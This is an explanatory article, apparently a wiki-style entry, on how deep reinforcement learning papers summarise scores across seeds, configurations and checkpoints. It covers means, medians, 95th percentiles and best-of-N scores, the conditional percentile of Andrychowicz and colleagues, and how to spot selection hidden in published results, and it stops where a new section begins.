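# Upper-percentile and best-of-many scores in deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, compared with means and medians

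## Background: runs, seeds, configurations and ways to summarise their scores

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns a task by trial and error. To compare algorithms on a benchmark, researchers train each one several times on a set of tasks, score every run and reduce the scores to one or two numbers per algorithm. Scores can vary widely between runs of the same algorithm, so the choice of summary matters. Most papers report a mean or a median. Some report a 95th percentile, the best run's score or the average of the best few, and a different algorithm can then rank first.

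### Agents and benchmarks

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game. At each step it observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. An episode is one playthrough from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often over millions of steps, to increase the return.

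An algorithm also has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. A full set of hyperparameter values is a configuration. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses an analogy with laboratory rats, in which the agent is one rat in a maze, an algorithm in a single configuration is a subspecies, and an algorithm whose hyperparameters are still open is the whole species. Papers usually make claims about an algorithm, either in one configuration or in general, but their evidence always comes from individual agents.

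A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of tasks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned 55 games for the Atari 2600 home console into tasks with a common interface, in which the agent receives the screen image, moves a joystick and earns the game's points. The suite drew wide attention after Deep Q-Networks (DQN), an algorithm from 2015, reached human-level play in a large fraction of the games (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*). Other suites simulate robots. In tasks such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the agent earns rewards for moving a jointed figure forward. The DeepMind Control Suite also uses simulated bodies, and its returns lie between 0 and 1,000.

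Games use different scoring scales, so researchers rescale scores before combining them across tasks. On Atari, random play usually counts as 0 and human play as 1. In the 2012 paper, one learner averaged 860 points on Asterix, where random play earned 288 and a human beginner earned 620. Its normalised score is (860 − 288) / (620 − 288), or about 1.72.

Most empirical reinforcement learning papers compare methods in this way. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that 131 of 144 such papers from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, benchmarked methods against each other.

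### Why two runs of the same code differ

A run is one complete training of an algorithm on one task, from scratch. Two runs of identical code diverge for two reasons, which Patterson and colleagues liken to nature and nurture. First, each agent starts with different random network weights. Second, each agent gets different experience, because the environment may be random and agents try random actions to explore. These differences in experience can grow because an agent produces its own training data, whereas an image classifier works through the same dataset whatever it has learned so far. An agent that stumbles on a reward early may collect more useful data from then on.

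A seed is the number that starts a run's random number generators. Repeating a run with the same seed should give the same result, but sometimes doesn't, because graphics processors and machine-learning software add some randomness that no seed controls (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*). Strictly, a run and a seed are therefore different things, though many papers use the words interchangeably. The Atari emulator used to add no randomness, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same outcome. Machado and colleagues changed that by introducing "sticky actions", which give the game a chance of, say, 25 percent of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one.

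Runs that differ only in their seed can score very differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a standard algorithm for simulated robots, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test on them gave p = 0.0016. This was one split of ten runs, so it shows only that such a gap can occur. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) used 100 runs on each of 59 tasks. On walker-stand, where a simulated body has to stand upright, a single configuration of PPO, another standard algorithm, produced returns from about 200 to about 900. They also trained image classifiers 100 times, and the results varied far less.

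### How many runs papers report

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues averaged 30 runs per game, using linear functions of hand-built features instead of large networks. DQN and its successors usually train for 200 million frames per game, which is about 38 days of play in real time. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, estimate that five such runs on each of 50 games take more than 1,000 GPU days.

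The number of runs fell accordingly. Agarwal and colleagues found that five or fewer runs have been common in well-known papers since DQN. Across the field, the usual range is 3 to 10. Tasks that need less compute have not raised the number much. Most papers on Atari 100k, a variant with 26 games and only two to three hours of play on each, still used three or five runs. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven influential papers. None averaged more than nine runs, and two reported only a top-k average, the mean of the k highest scores, using the best five runs in one case and the best two or three in the other.

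Recent papers differ in how many seeds they use. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a project in which language models rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms, uses three per task. On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the three runs of its DQN baseline scored from −31.6 to 180.0. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses ten seeds because three were too few to settle the order of the methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds" in the reinforcement learning stage of language model training either.

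### Mean, median, percentile and maximum

Suppose a researcher trains two algorithms, A and B, ten times each on one task, with one configuration apiece. The scores below are invented, and sorted from low to high:

- A: 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65, 66
- B: 5, 8, 12, 40, 55, 62, 70, 85, 92, 95

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The median is the middle score or, with an even number of runs, the value halfway between the two middle scores. The maximum is the highest score. The 95th percentile is the value that 5 percent of scores exceed, but ten runs can't match this definition exactly because 5 percent of ten is half a run.

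Linear interpolation, the default in much statistical software, places the 95th percentile of n sorted scores at position 1 + 0.95 × (n − 1). With ten scores the position is 9.55, so the percentile lies 55 percent of the way from the ninth score to the tenth. This gives 65 + 0.55 × 1 = 65.55 for A and 92 + 0.55 × 3 = 93.65 for B. Another convention, nearest rank, rounds up to a whole run and would return the tenth score, which is the maximum. A paper should name the convention it follows.

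| Algorithm | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.1 | 59.0 | 65.55 | 66 |
| B | 52.4 | 58.5 | 93.65 | 95 |

A leads B by 6.7 points on the mean and half a point on the median, but B leads by 29 points on the maximum, about 28 on the 95th percentile and 26 on the top-3 average (90.7 to 64.7). These figures are all calculated correctly from the same twenty scores, but they are point estimates, without confidence intervals to show how uncertain they are.

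The disagreement arises because four of B's runs scored higher than all of A's, while three nearly failed. Real algorithms can produce similarly split results. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, about 30 percent of PPO runs failed on pendulum-swingup, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, while a large share of the others did well. The choice of summary hardly matters when scores cluster as tightly as A's, and its four summary values lie within seven points of each other.

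With so few runs, a 95th percentile is also nearly a maximum. For ten runs, the interpolation gives the best run a weight of 55 percent and the second best 45 percent, and the other eight affect the result only by ranking lower. The best run's weight is 80 percent for five runs and 90 percent for three. The highest score drops out of the calculation only when there are at least 21 runs.

### The full table of results

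A real experiment produces far more than ten scores on one task. Its results form a table with four dimensions: the task, the configuration, the seed and the checkpoint, which is the point in training when the researcher evaluates the agent. An experiment with 26 games, 20 configurations, 5 seeds and 50 checkpoints fills 26 × 20 × 5 × 50 = 130,000 cells, and each cell is usually already an average over several episodes. To reduce this table to a single number, researchers need a rule for summarising the scores along each dimension.

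| Dimension | Common rules for collapsing it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | last one; average of the final episodes; average over all of training; best one |
| Seeds | mean; median; top-k average; percentile; maximum |
| Configurations | one default for everything; the best of those tried; percentile |
| Tasks | mean, median or interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half) of normalised scores |

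A run's score depends on which checkpoints or episodes are counted, and an agent can do well under one rule and badly under another. Bellemare and colleagues switched learning off after 5,000 episodes and averaged the scores of the next 500. The DQN researchers evaluated their agent at intervals and reported the score of the best policy they had seen. Machado and colleagues recommend averaging the last episodes of training (the last 100 in their own benchmark), so that an agent that peaks early and then collapses gets a low score. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) averages over the entire training, which favours algorithms that learn fast.

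Words like "median" are ambiguous unless the reader knows whether they apply to runs, games or something else. In Atari papers, the "median human-normalised score" is usually a median over games. Researchers average the scores of each game's runs, then take the median of those averages, so the result doesn't show how the median run scored.

The order of averaging and selecting also affects the result. For example, one configuration might score 40 and 80 on two seeds, and another 60 and 62. Averaging over seeds and then picking the better configuration gives 61. Picking the better configuration for each seed and then averaging gives 70. The highest single score is 80. The last two rules depend more on the lucky 80, and selecting scores because they are high inflates the result.

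### Percentiles over seeds and percentiles over configurations

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) distinguishes variation over time within a run, across runs, and across repeated episodes of a finished policy. Its "across runs" category can include variation from both seeds and hyperparameters, which is reasonable for a general measure of reliability but too coarse for an upper percentile.

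For a single configuration trained with many seeds, the 95th percentile is the score that about one retraining in twenty would exceed by luck. The 95th percentile over configurations is the score that one in twenty of the settings tried exceeds, so it depends on which settings somebody chose to try. Both seeds and configurations can have large effects on scores. As an example of a configuration effect, PPO averaged 2,201 on HalfCheetah in Henderson and colleagues' tests with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Readers can copy the better network, but a lucky seed is of little use once anything else in the setup changes.

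Suppose now that B's ten scores came from ten learning rates, with one run for each. B's row of the table would stay the same, but 93.65 would be a rough estimate of the score a well-chosen learning rate achieves. The estimate is rough because one run per learning rate isn't enough to tell a good setting from a lucky run. That takes several runs of every configuration. Patterson and colleagues give the total number of runs as N × H, for N runs of each of H configurations, so five seeds for each of 20 configurations make 100 runs on every task.

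A percentile over configurations also depends on which configurations the researcher chooses to test. Adding ten learning rates that each score 0 to B's ten lowers the median from 58.5 to 2.5, but the 95th percentile only from 93.65 to 92.15, even though the algorithm is the same. Each new seed, by contrast, is another draw from the same distribution, so adding seeds just makes the estimate of the percentile more accurate.

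## Deciding whether an upper percentile answers the question being asked

Most people read a benchmark score as a forecast of what they would get themselves. The mean or median suits someone who plans to train an algorithm once with its published settings. Both underestimate the score that matters to an engineer who will tune the hyperparameters first, or to a company that can train twenty agents and install only the best. An upper percentile can suit these two cases if it is taken over configurations for the engineer and over seeds for the company.

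| What the reader will do | Suitable summary | What differs between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Train once with fixed settings | Mean or median over seeds | Seed |
| Try several configurations, keep the best one | Upper percentile over configurations, with several seeds for each | Configuration |
| Train N times, keep the best policy | Upper percentile or maximum over seeds, matched to N | Seed |

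For a single run, the choice between mean and median depends on how the result will be used. A new run has an even chance of beating the median. The mean is better for someone who will do many runs and cares about their total, because the size of every failure affects that total.

The choice between the invented algorithms A and B depends on how many times the user plans to train the one chosen. A's ten scores lay between 52 and 66, and B's between 5 and 95. If a user trains each algorithm once, the odds are almost even, because B wins 49 of the 100 possible pairings of an A run with a B run and ties one. But four of B's ten runs scored higher than all of A's. If those ten runs are typical, a user who trains B three times has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6^3) of getting at least one such run, and five runs raise the chance to 92 percent. B is therefore the better choice for someone who can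 train it several times and keep the best run, but it is risky for anyone else because three of its ten runs nearly failed.

### The dispute over peak performance

Researchers in stochastic optimisation argued about this years before DQN. Their algorithms, such as evolutionary algorithms and simulated ant colonies, use randomness to search for good solutions, such as short delivery routes, so each run can produce a different result. In 2002, Eiben and Jelasity criticised the habit of ranking these algorithms by their average result and proposed comparing them by the best solution found. Users, they wrote, often want "the best solution found in X runs or within Y days", which they called peak performance. For example, a firm that runs a route planner fifty times overnight will use only the shortest route.

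Birattari and Dorigo (2007), in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*, rejected the proposal because nobody else can reproduce a best result. Another researcher who repeats the ten runs with new seeds will get a different maximum, and one who does a hundred runs will probably get a higher one. They agreed that it is "perfectly legitimate" to run an algorithm A many times and use the best result. But the procedure "run A N times and return the best result" is a different algorithm, A^N, whose results also vary. Each batch of N runs is only one trial of A^N, so measuring the performance of A^10 over 30 trials would take 300 runs of A.

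Ivković, Jakobović and Golub (2016), in *Measuring performance of optimization algorithms in evolutionary computation*, argued that the mean is of little use to users, since few of them care about the sum of many solutions, and that it fits badly with the practice of running an algorithm several times and keeping the best result. But they also accepted that a single best result is not a measure of an algorithm, though they thought a solution that beats every known one is worth reporting as a fact about the problem. By the same reasoning, if a reinforcement learning paper claims only that an agent can finish a game that no agent had finished before, one successful run is enough to establish that, however many others failed.

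Ivković and colleagues proposed quantiles instead. The q-quantile is the score that a share q of runs falls at or below, so the 95th percentile is the 0.95-quantile. As a researcher adds runs, the estimated 95th percentile stabilizes, but the maximum can only stay the same or rise, so it reflects the number of runs as well as the algorithm. A quantile also gives the chance that a new run will score at least as high.

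Quantiles also work when researchers set a target return and count the training steps an agent needs to reach it. If 30 percent of runs never reach the target, the mean number of steps is undefined, but the median still exists.

A follow-up, *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022), tried the idea on seven algorithms and 20 test problems, with 101 runs per experiment. Lower scores were better, so the researchers used the 10th percentile for peak performance, the median for average performance and the 90th percentile for bad cases. The mean and median gave different answers on six problems. On closer analysis, the median's answer was better on five of these, and the sixth was nearly a tie. Using 101 runs avoids interpolation, because the 95th percentile is exactly the 96th score from the bottom, with five runs above it.

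### The chance of reaching a percentile in n runs

Quantiles can also be used to predict the result of A^N without running whole batches. One run falls short of the q-quantile with probability q. If the runs are independent, all n fall short with probability q^n, so the best of n reaches the q-quantile with probability 1 − q^n. Ivković and colleagues write the rule as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single run is good enough. For example, the best of 20 runs reaches the 95th percentile with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64.

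| Runs | Reaches the median | Reaches the 90th percentile | Reaches the 95th percentile | Reaches the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 20 | >0.999 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 50 | >0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

More than a third of users who train 20 agents will not get a score at or above the 95th percentile. A user needs 14 runs for a better than even chance of getting one and 59 runs for a 95 percent chance. With five runs the chance is under a quarter, so a 95th percentile over seeds is a poor forecast for anyone doing the usual three to ten runs.

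By the same rule, repeated runs make a weak algorithm dependable when each run takes little compute. The textbook chapter *Local Search* gives the example of an algorithm that succeeds 20 percent of the time. Running it 21 times independently is enough to raise the chance of at least one success to 99 percent.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the percentile is accurate. The runs aren't independent if, for example, they all start from the same pretrained network and that network happens to be a good one. If a score taken for the 95th percentile is really the 90th, the chance of reaching it in 20 runs is 88 percent instead of 64, and if it is really the 98th, the chance is only 33 percent. Estimates from ten runs can easily be that far off.

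### When the best of N runs is a fair result

It is legitimate to measure A^N, the best of N runs of algorithm A, but a comparison is fair only if it counts the training steps from all N runs. Twenty runs of a million steps use 20 million steps, so a competing algorithm B should get 20 million too. Weise, Wu and Wagner (2018), in *An Improved Generic BET-AND-RUN Strategy for Speeding Up Stochastic Local Search*, point out that someone with a fixed amount of time can use all of it on one long run or divide it among several independent restarts. A paper that presents A^20 as an improvement should therefore compare it with both B^20 and a single run of B that is 20 times as long.

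Large benchmarks often require a prohibitive amount of compute. Scaling up Agarwal and Castro's estimate gives more than 4,000 GPU days for a single trial of A^20 on 50 Atari games.

The user also needs a way to recognise the best run. In route planning this is easy, because the user can add up the distances. In reinforcement learning, a policy's score is an average over a limited number of episodes, and the policy with the highest average among 20 probably benefited from some luck in those episodes. Running the chosen policy on new episodes and reporting that result corrects for this, and takes little computation compared with training. The new episodes should also resemble the intended use, since the best of 20 policies in a simulator may not be the best on a real robot.

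In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers may be able to try only a few policies in the real environment. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) therefore estimates the expected best score when a user trains N policies but can test only B of them, picked at random. When B was small, behavioural cloning, which imitates the behaviour in the data, was often a better choice than the offline reinforcement learning algorithms. Comparing only each algorithm's best policy would have hidden this, because that assumes users can test every policy they train.

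A best-of-N score suits users who will keep the trained policy. A company can copy one good network onto a thousand robots, but if it changes the robots' sensors and has to retrain, it needs another N runs to have the same chance of a good network. Most benchmark papers compare algorithms that others will retrain, so this reason for reporting best-of-N doesn't apply to them, though some have averaged only their best runs without giving any such reason.

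Research on language models uses a related measure called pass@k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues drew k answers to each problem from one trained model and counted the problem as solved if any answer passed an automatic check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a success rate of 1 percent becomes 72 percent at k = 128. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at large k, by about 9 percent in one case on the mathematics benchmark Minerva at k = 128. Some of this may be luck, because in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) a base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The base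 model doesn't always overtake, either. In *AuXSpec* (2026), on formal specifications for programs, the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its starting model at every k up to 256, where it solved 96.3 percent of problems against 85.7. Pass@k resembles a best-of-N score, but its attempts all come from one trained model rather than from separate training runs, so even a very large k can't show how differently a second training of the same model might turn out.

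### A 95th percentile over configurations, step by step

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues make the most thorough use of an upper percentile for tuned agents. They wanted to know which implementation details matter in algorithms like PPO, which learn from data that the current policy has just collected. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices, from the loss function to the initial network weights, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid.

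The researchers would have learned little from averaging over random settings. When they drew every choice at random, agents learned almost nothing, because a single bad value can ruin a run and the risk grows with the number of choices. For example, if each choice has a 10 percent chance of ruining the run, 35 percent of configurations avoid this with ten choices, but only half a percent do with fifty. The researchers couldn't vary one choice at a time either, because choices interact. A new batch size may look bad unless the learning rate changes too.

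Their procedure was as follows.

1. They sorted the choices into eight groups that were likely to interact, such as network architecture or optimisers, and ran a separate experiment for each. The learning rate was part of every group. Choices outside the group stayed at a base configuration close to a well-known PPO implementation.
2. They drew configurations at random within the group, 2,000 or 4,000 for each task.
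3. They trained three agents per configuration, with different seeds, for one million steps, or two million on Ant and Humanoid.
4. Every 100,000 steps they froze the policy and averaged its return over 100 episodes. The average of these evaluations was the run's score, which rewards fast learning as well as a good final policy.
5. The median of the three runs became the configuration's score.
6. For each value of a choice, they collected all configurations with that value and took the 95th percentile of their scores.

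Step 6 gives what Andrychowicz and colleagues call the conditional 95th percentile. Their experiment on policy losses compared six loss functions, the formulas that training uses to adjust the policy. It covered 2,000 configurations per task, about 333 for each loss, and trained 30,000 agents in all. The 95th percentile of a loss's scores on a task represents how well that loss can perform once someone has tuned the other choices in the group. As a cross-check, they also looked at the top 5 percent of all configurations. They had sampled the six losses equally often, so each should make up about a sixth of that 5 percent if the choice of loss made no difference.

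They added a confidence interval based on the binomial distribution. Of the 333 scores, the number that fall below the true 95th percentile varies by chance, and is between about 308 and 324 in 95 percent of cases. The interval therefore runs from roughly the 308th to the 324th lowest score. It accounts for chance in which configurations they drew, but not for their choice of which values to include in the draw.

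The conditional percentile can reveal large effects. Papers rarely mention how they initialise the policy, but starting training with smaller weights in the last layer of the policy network raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. A mean over configurations might have obscured this effect because it would include many agents that failed for other reasons.

### Why the 95th percentile stands for about 20 configurations

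Andrychowicz and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as the performance to expect from random search with a budget of roughly 20 configurations. Twenty random scores divide the percentile scale into 21 gaps, which are equal on average. The highest score has 20 of these gaps below it, so its expected rank is 20/21, or about the 95th percentile. For n configurations, the expected rank is n/(n + 1), which gives the 83rd percentile for five configurations and the 99th for about a hundred.

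This is an average position, and any one search can land well above or below it. The appendix lists the quantiles over all configurations for each experiment, and these are the figures for policy losses:

| Quantile | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1,490 | 994 | 1,103 | 1,224 | 459 |
| 95th percentile | 1,727 | 1,080 | 1,297 | 1,630 | 565 |
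| 99th percentile | 2,290 | 1,363 | 1,621 | 2,611 | 869 |
| Maximum | 2,862 | 2,048 | 1,901 | 3,435 | 1,351 |

By the 1 − q^n rule, a random search of 20 of these configurations for Ant has a 64 percent chance of finding one that scores at least 1,727. The best configuration scores below 1,490 in 12 percent of such searches and at least 2,290 in 18 percent. The maximum, 2,862, came from trying 2,000 configurations, so a search of 20 is unlikely to find it. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the maximum is at least about twice the 95th percentile.

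A budget of 20 configurations also means 60 runs, since every configuration has three seeds. Someone who trains each configuration once needs only 20 runs, but may well pick a configuration that was merely lucky. The median of three runs offers some protection. If a single run exceeds a given score 5 percent of the time, the median of three exceeds it only 0.7 percent of the time, because at least two of the three runs have to exceed it. The maximum of three would exceed it 14 percent of the time.

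The 95th percentile of the medians still reflects some luck. If the configurations made no difference and all variation came from seeds, it would still lie at about the 86th percentile of individual runs, and a user who retrained the "good" configuration would get a lower score on average. Much of this luck should cancel when Andrychowicz and colleagues compare two values of a choice, because both values are treated the same way. It cancels less well if one value makes runs more erratic than the other. Measuring the actual score of a tuned agent requires fresh runs of the chosen configuration.

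The percentile also reflects separate tuning for every task, and the best settings for different tasks can conflict. Normalising the targets of the value network, which predicts future reward, was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. A user who wants one configuration for all five tasks, as is common on Atari, should expect lower scores than the five separate percentiles.

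### Does the method favour insensitive algorithms?

In the policy-loss experiment, PPO had the highest 95th percentile on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. Andrychowicz and colleagues caution that, because they drew each loss's own hyperparameters at random, a loss that works with almost any value will look better than one that needs a particular value, even if that value is easy to find.

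The objection is serious because the hyperparameter ranges differed so much between losses. PPO's clipping threshold, which limits how far each update can change the policy, had four values from 0.1 to 0.5. V-MPO, another loss, had nine values of one hyperparameter, from 0.0001 to 1. AWR, a third, had eight values of one hyperparameter, from 0.0001 to 0.3, and four of another. If only one or two of V-MPO's nine values work well, most of its configurations will perform poorly, whereas all of PPO's may be reasonable.

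To answer the objection, they fixed each loss's own hyperparameter at its best value (for AWR, only the more important of its two) and took the 95th percentile again. PPO still scored highest on Ant and Humanoid, the hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three. The original PPO paper had not used Ant or Humanoid, so nobody had tuned PPO's default settings on them.

This is a good answer, although PPO's lead is less clear than before on some of the easier tasks. The procedure is biased against PPO, because picking the best of nine values, with only about 37 configurations behind each, leaves more room for luck than picking the best of four, with about 83 behind each. PPO still led on the two hardest tasks. The advantage PPO gets from the base configuration is more worrying. Everything outside the group was fixed near PPO's defaults, and the other losses might have done better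 with a different network or batch size. Andrychowicz and colleagues say they didn't set out to show that one loss is better in general, since some of the losses were designed for other settings.

For a user with a small budget, sensitivity is a drawback, and the percentile should reflect it. If an algorithm works with only one setting in a hundred, a user who tries twenty at random has an 18 percent chance of finding one that works, by the 1 − q^n rule. The objection is stronger when good values are already known, for instance from an earlier paper, because a user would then start from those rather than from a random draw. In that case, comparing each loss at its best value is more relevant.

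### The effect of the search range

The eight experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues show how much a percentile over configurations can change with the configurations in the draw. All of them used the same five tasks and much the same base configuration, but their 95th percentiles differ widely:

| Group of choices varied | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
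| Policy losses | 1,727 | 1,080 | 1,297 | 1,630 | 565 |
| Network architecture | 2,494 | 2,120 | 1,349 | 2,382 | 637 |
| Normalisation and clipping | 2,287 | 1,716 | 1,662 | 2,165 | 1,564 |
| Advantage estimation | 2,114 | 1,535 | 1,777 | 2,374 | 1,185 |
| Training setup | 2,484 | 1,673 | 1,853 | 2,655 | 1,431 |
| Timesteps | 1,654 | 1,235 | 1,675 | 2,158 | 810 |
| Optimisers | 2,388 | 1,124 | 1,728 | 2,726 | 797 |
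| Regularisation | 2,600 | 1,870 | 1,707 | 2,832 | 814 |

The figure ranges from 1,654 to 2,600 on Ant, and the highest on Walker2d is nearly three times the lowest. A paper could report any of the Ant scores as "the 95th percentile of a tuned on-policy agent on Ant", and a reader who didn't know the search range could mistake the difference between two such scores for progress.

Poor options lower the percentile. In the policy-loss experiment, a third of the configurations used two losses that did worse than the rest on every task. In the extreme case, if only one of the six losses could reach the top scores, the best 5 percent of all configurations would be the best 30 percent of that loss's configurations, so the overall 95th percentile would be that loss's 70th. Taking the percentile separately for each loss removes the effect of poor losses, but not the effect of poor values for the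 other choices in the group, such as the learning rate.

Adding a good option, by contrast, raises the percentile. The normalisation experiment produced the highest Walker2d figure in the table, and one likely reason is that half of its configurations switched off value normalisation, which hurts performance on that task. Researchers also adjust the range of options as they learn. In the architecture experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that agents did better with separate networks for the policy and the value function than with a shared one, so they reran the experiment with separate networks only. That was sensible for studying the remaining choices, but it also raises the percentile by removing the weaker half of the search space.

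A percentile over configurations is hard to interpret unless the paper lists every range, the values in it and how often it drew each one. Andrychowicz and colleagues do this for all eight experiments. Comparing two algorithms is harder still, because they may not share the same hyperparameters and there is no neutral way to equate four values of one hyperparameter with nine values of another. The best a researcher can do is choose the ranges before seeing any results and put the same effort into each algorithm.

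### Matching the percentile to the tuning budget

Even with the ranges settled, the 95th percentile suits only readers who can try about 20 configurations, and a different budget can change the ranking. On Ant, the regularisation experiment scores higher than the architecture experiment at the 90th percentile (2,158 to 2,098) and the 95th (2,600 to 2,494), but lower at the 99th (2,956 to 3,138). The order changes in the same way on Humanoid. A reader would therefore do better to search over regularisation with time for 20 configurations, but over network architecture with time for a hundred.

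Researchers in language processing faced the same problem. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, recommends plotting the expected best score against the number of configurations tried. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) recounts one of the earlier paper's main findings, that a small model can look better than a large one when the tuning budget is small and worse when it is large. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) points out that reporting only the maximum hides the experiments that went into finding it. Readers then can't tell what score they would get with fewer experiments.

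A curve of this kind lets a reader who can try five configurations and a reader who can try a hundred each find the result for their own budget. It needs no extra training, because the configurations from one random search are enough to estimate the expected best for every smaller budget. If there is room for only one number, the n/(n + 1) formula gives the percentile that fits the readers' likely budget, which is the 91st for ten configurations and the 75th for three.

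## Finding the selection hidden in a published score

A best-of-N score can be useful to some readers, but only if they know it is one. Papers rarely mention the selection in the abstract. It usually appears in a figure caption, an appendix or the evaluation code, while the main text presents the result as the agent's performance. To find the selection, a reader can go through the table of results one dimension at a time and work out how the researchers reduced many scores to one.

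### Four questions to ask

The dimensions to check are the seeds, the configurations, the checkpoints and the evaluation episodes behind each score. For each of them, ask:

1. Did the researchers take a maximum or a top-k average, or did they keep everything?
2. How many candidates did they choose from?
3. Did they choose separately for each task, or once for all tasks?
4. Did they score the baselines by the same rule?

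| Dimension | Signs of selection | Signs of no selection |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | "Best seeds", "top 3 runs" | Mean or median over every run |
| Configurations | The best result of a search, with no new runs afterwards | One configuration, fixed before the reported runs |
| Checkpoints | "Best score during training" | Final network weights, or the last 100 episodes |
| Evaluation episodes | The same episodes pick the policy and supply its score | New episodes after the choice |

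The number of candidates can be hard to find, because a caption may give the number of runs kept but not the number trained. Selecting at more than one stage also multiplies the candidates. A paper that keeps the best of ten checkpoints for each of eight configurations, then reports the best configuration, chooses from 80 scores. Because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, this inflates the result less than choosing from 80 separate runs would, but more than choosing from eight.

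Choosing the best configuration separately for each task can inflate a score through luck far more than choosing one configuration for all tasks. With eight configurations and 26 games, researchers who choose one configuration for every game report the best of eight possible sets of results, while those who choose game by game report the best of 8^26, or about 3 × 10^23.

How the baselines were scored matters most in a comparison. If a new algorithm is scored by the best of 50 runs and the old one by the average of five, some of the gap comes from the difference in scoring. Even when both are scored by a top-k average, that measure favours the algorithm whose runs vary more. In the invented example, algorithm B led A by 26 points on the top-3 average, despite its lower mean.

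These questions need a separate answer for each figure and table, since one paper can use several selection rules. The quickest way to find the answers is to check the captions, then the appendix on experimental setup, then the hyperparameter table. If the source of a score is still unclear, the released code may show whether the evaluation script keeps the last score or the highest.

### Papers that kept only their best runs

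Henderson and colleagues complained in 2017 that some papers average only their best runs. Colas and colleagues, who studied how many runs an experiment needs, made the same complaint. Four papers from 2016 to 2021 disclose the practice and show how it worked.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which trains one network from many copies of the game running in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, which adds extra learning tasks to A3C, such as learning how to change the pixels on the screen. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system that collects experience across hundreds of processes. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to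 credit an action for a reward that arrives much later.

| Agent | Runs kept | Runs trained | What differed between runs | Treatment of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C (learning-speed plot) | Best 5 | 50 per game | Learning rate, seed | DQN: all 5 runs of one configuration |
| UNREAL | Best 3 at every point in training | 50 per game | Learning rate, other settings, seed | A3C: same rule |
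| IMPALA (single tasks) | Best 3 by final return | 24 per task | Learning rate, two other settings, seed | A3C and a variant: same rule |
| Synthetic Returns (Skiing) | Best 4 | 40 | Learning rate, other settings, seed | IMPALA: best 4, number trained not given |

These averages are similar to a 95th-percentile score. For the run with rank k from the bottom, the n/(n + 1) formula becomes k/(n + 1). The best five of 50 runs have ranks 46 to 50, so on average they lie at about the 94th percentile. The same calculation gives about the 94th percentile for the best four of 40, the 92nd for the best three of 24 and the 96th for the best three of 50.

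The captions give no reasons for the rules, but one is probably that the runs came from a random search, and an average over all of them would have included learning rates that nobody would use. However, each configuration had only one run, so a place in the top five may reflect a good learning rate or just a lucky seed.

### One paper, several rules

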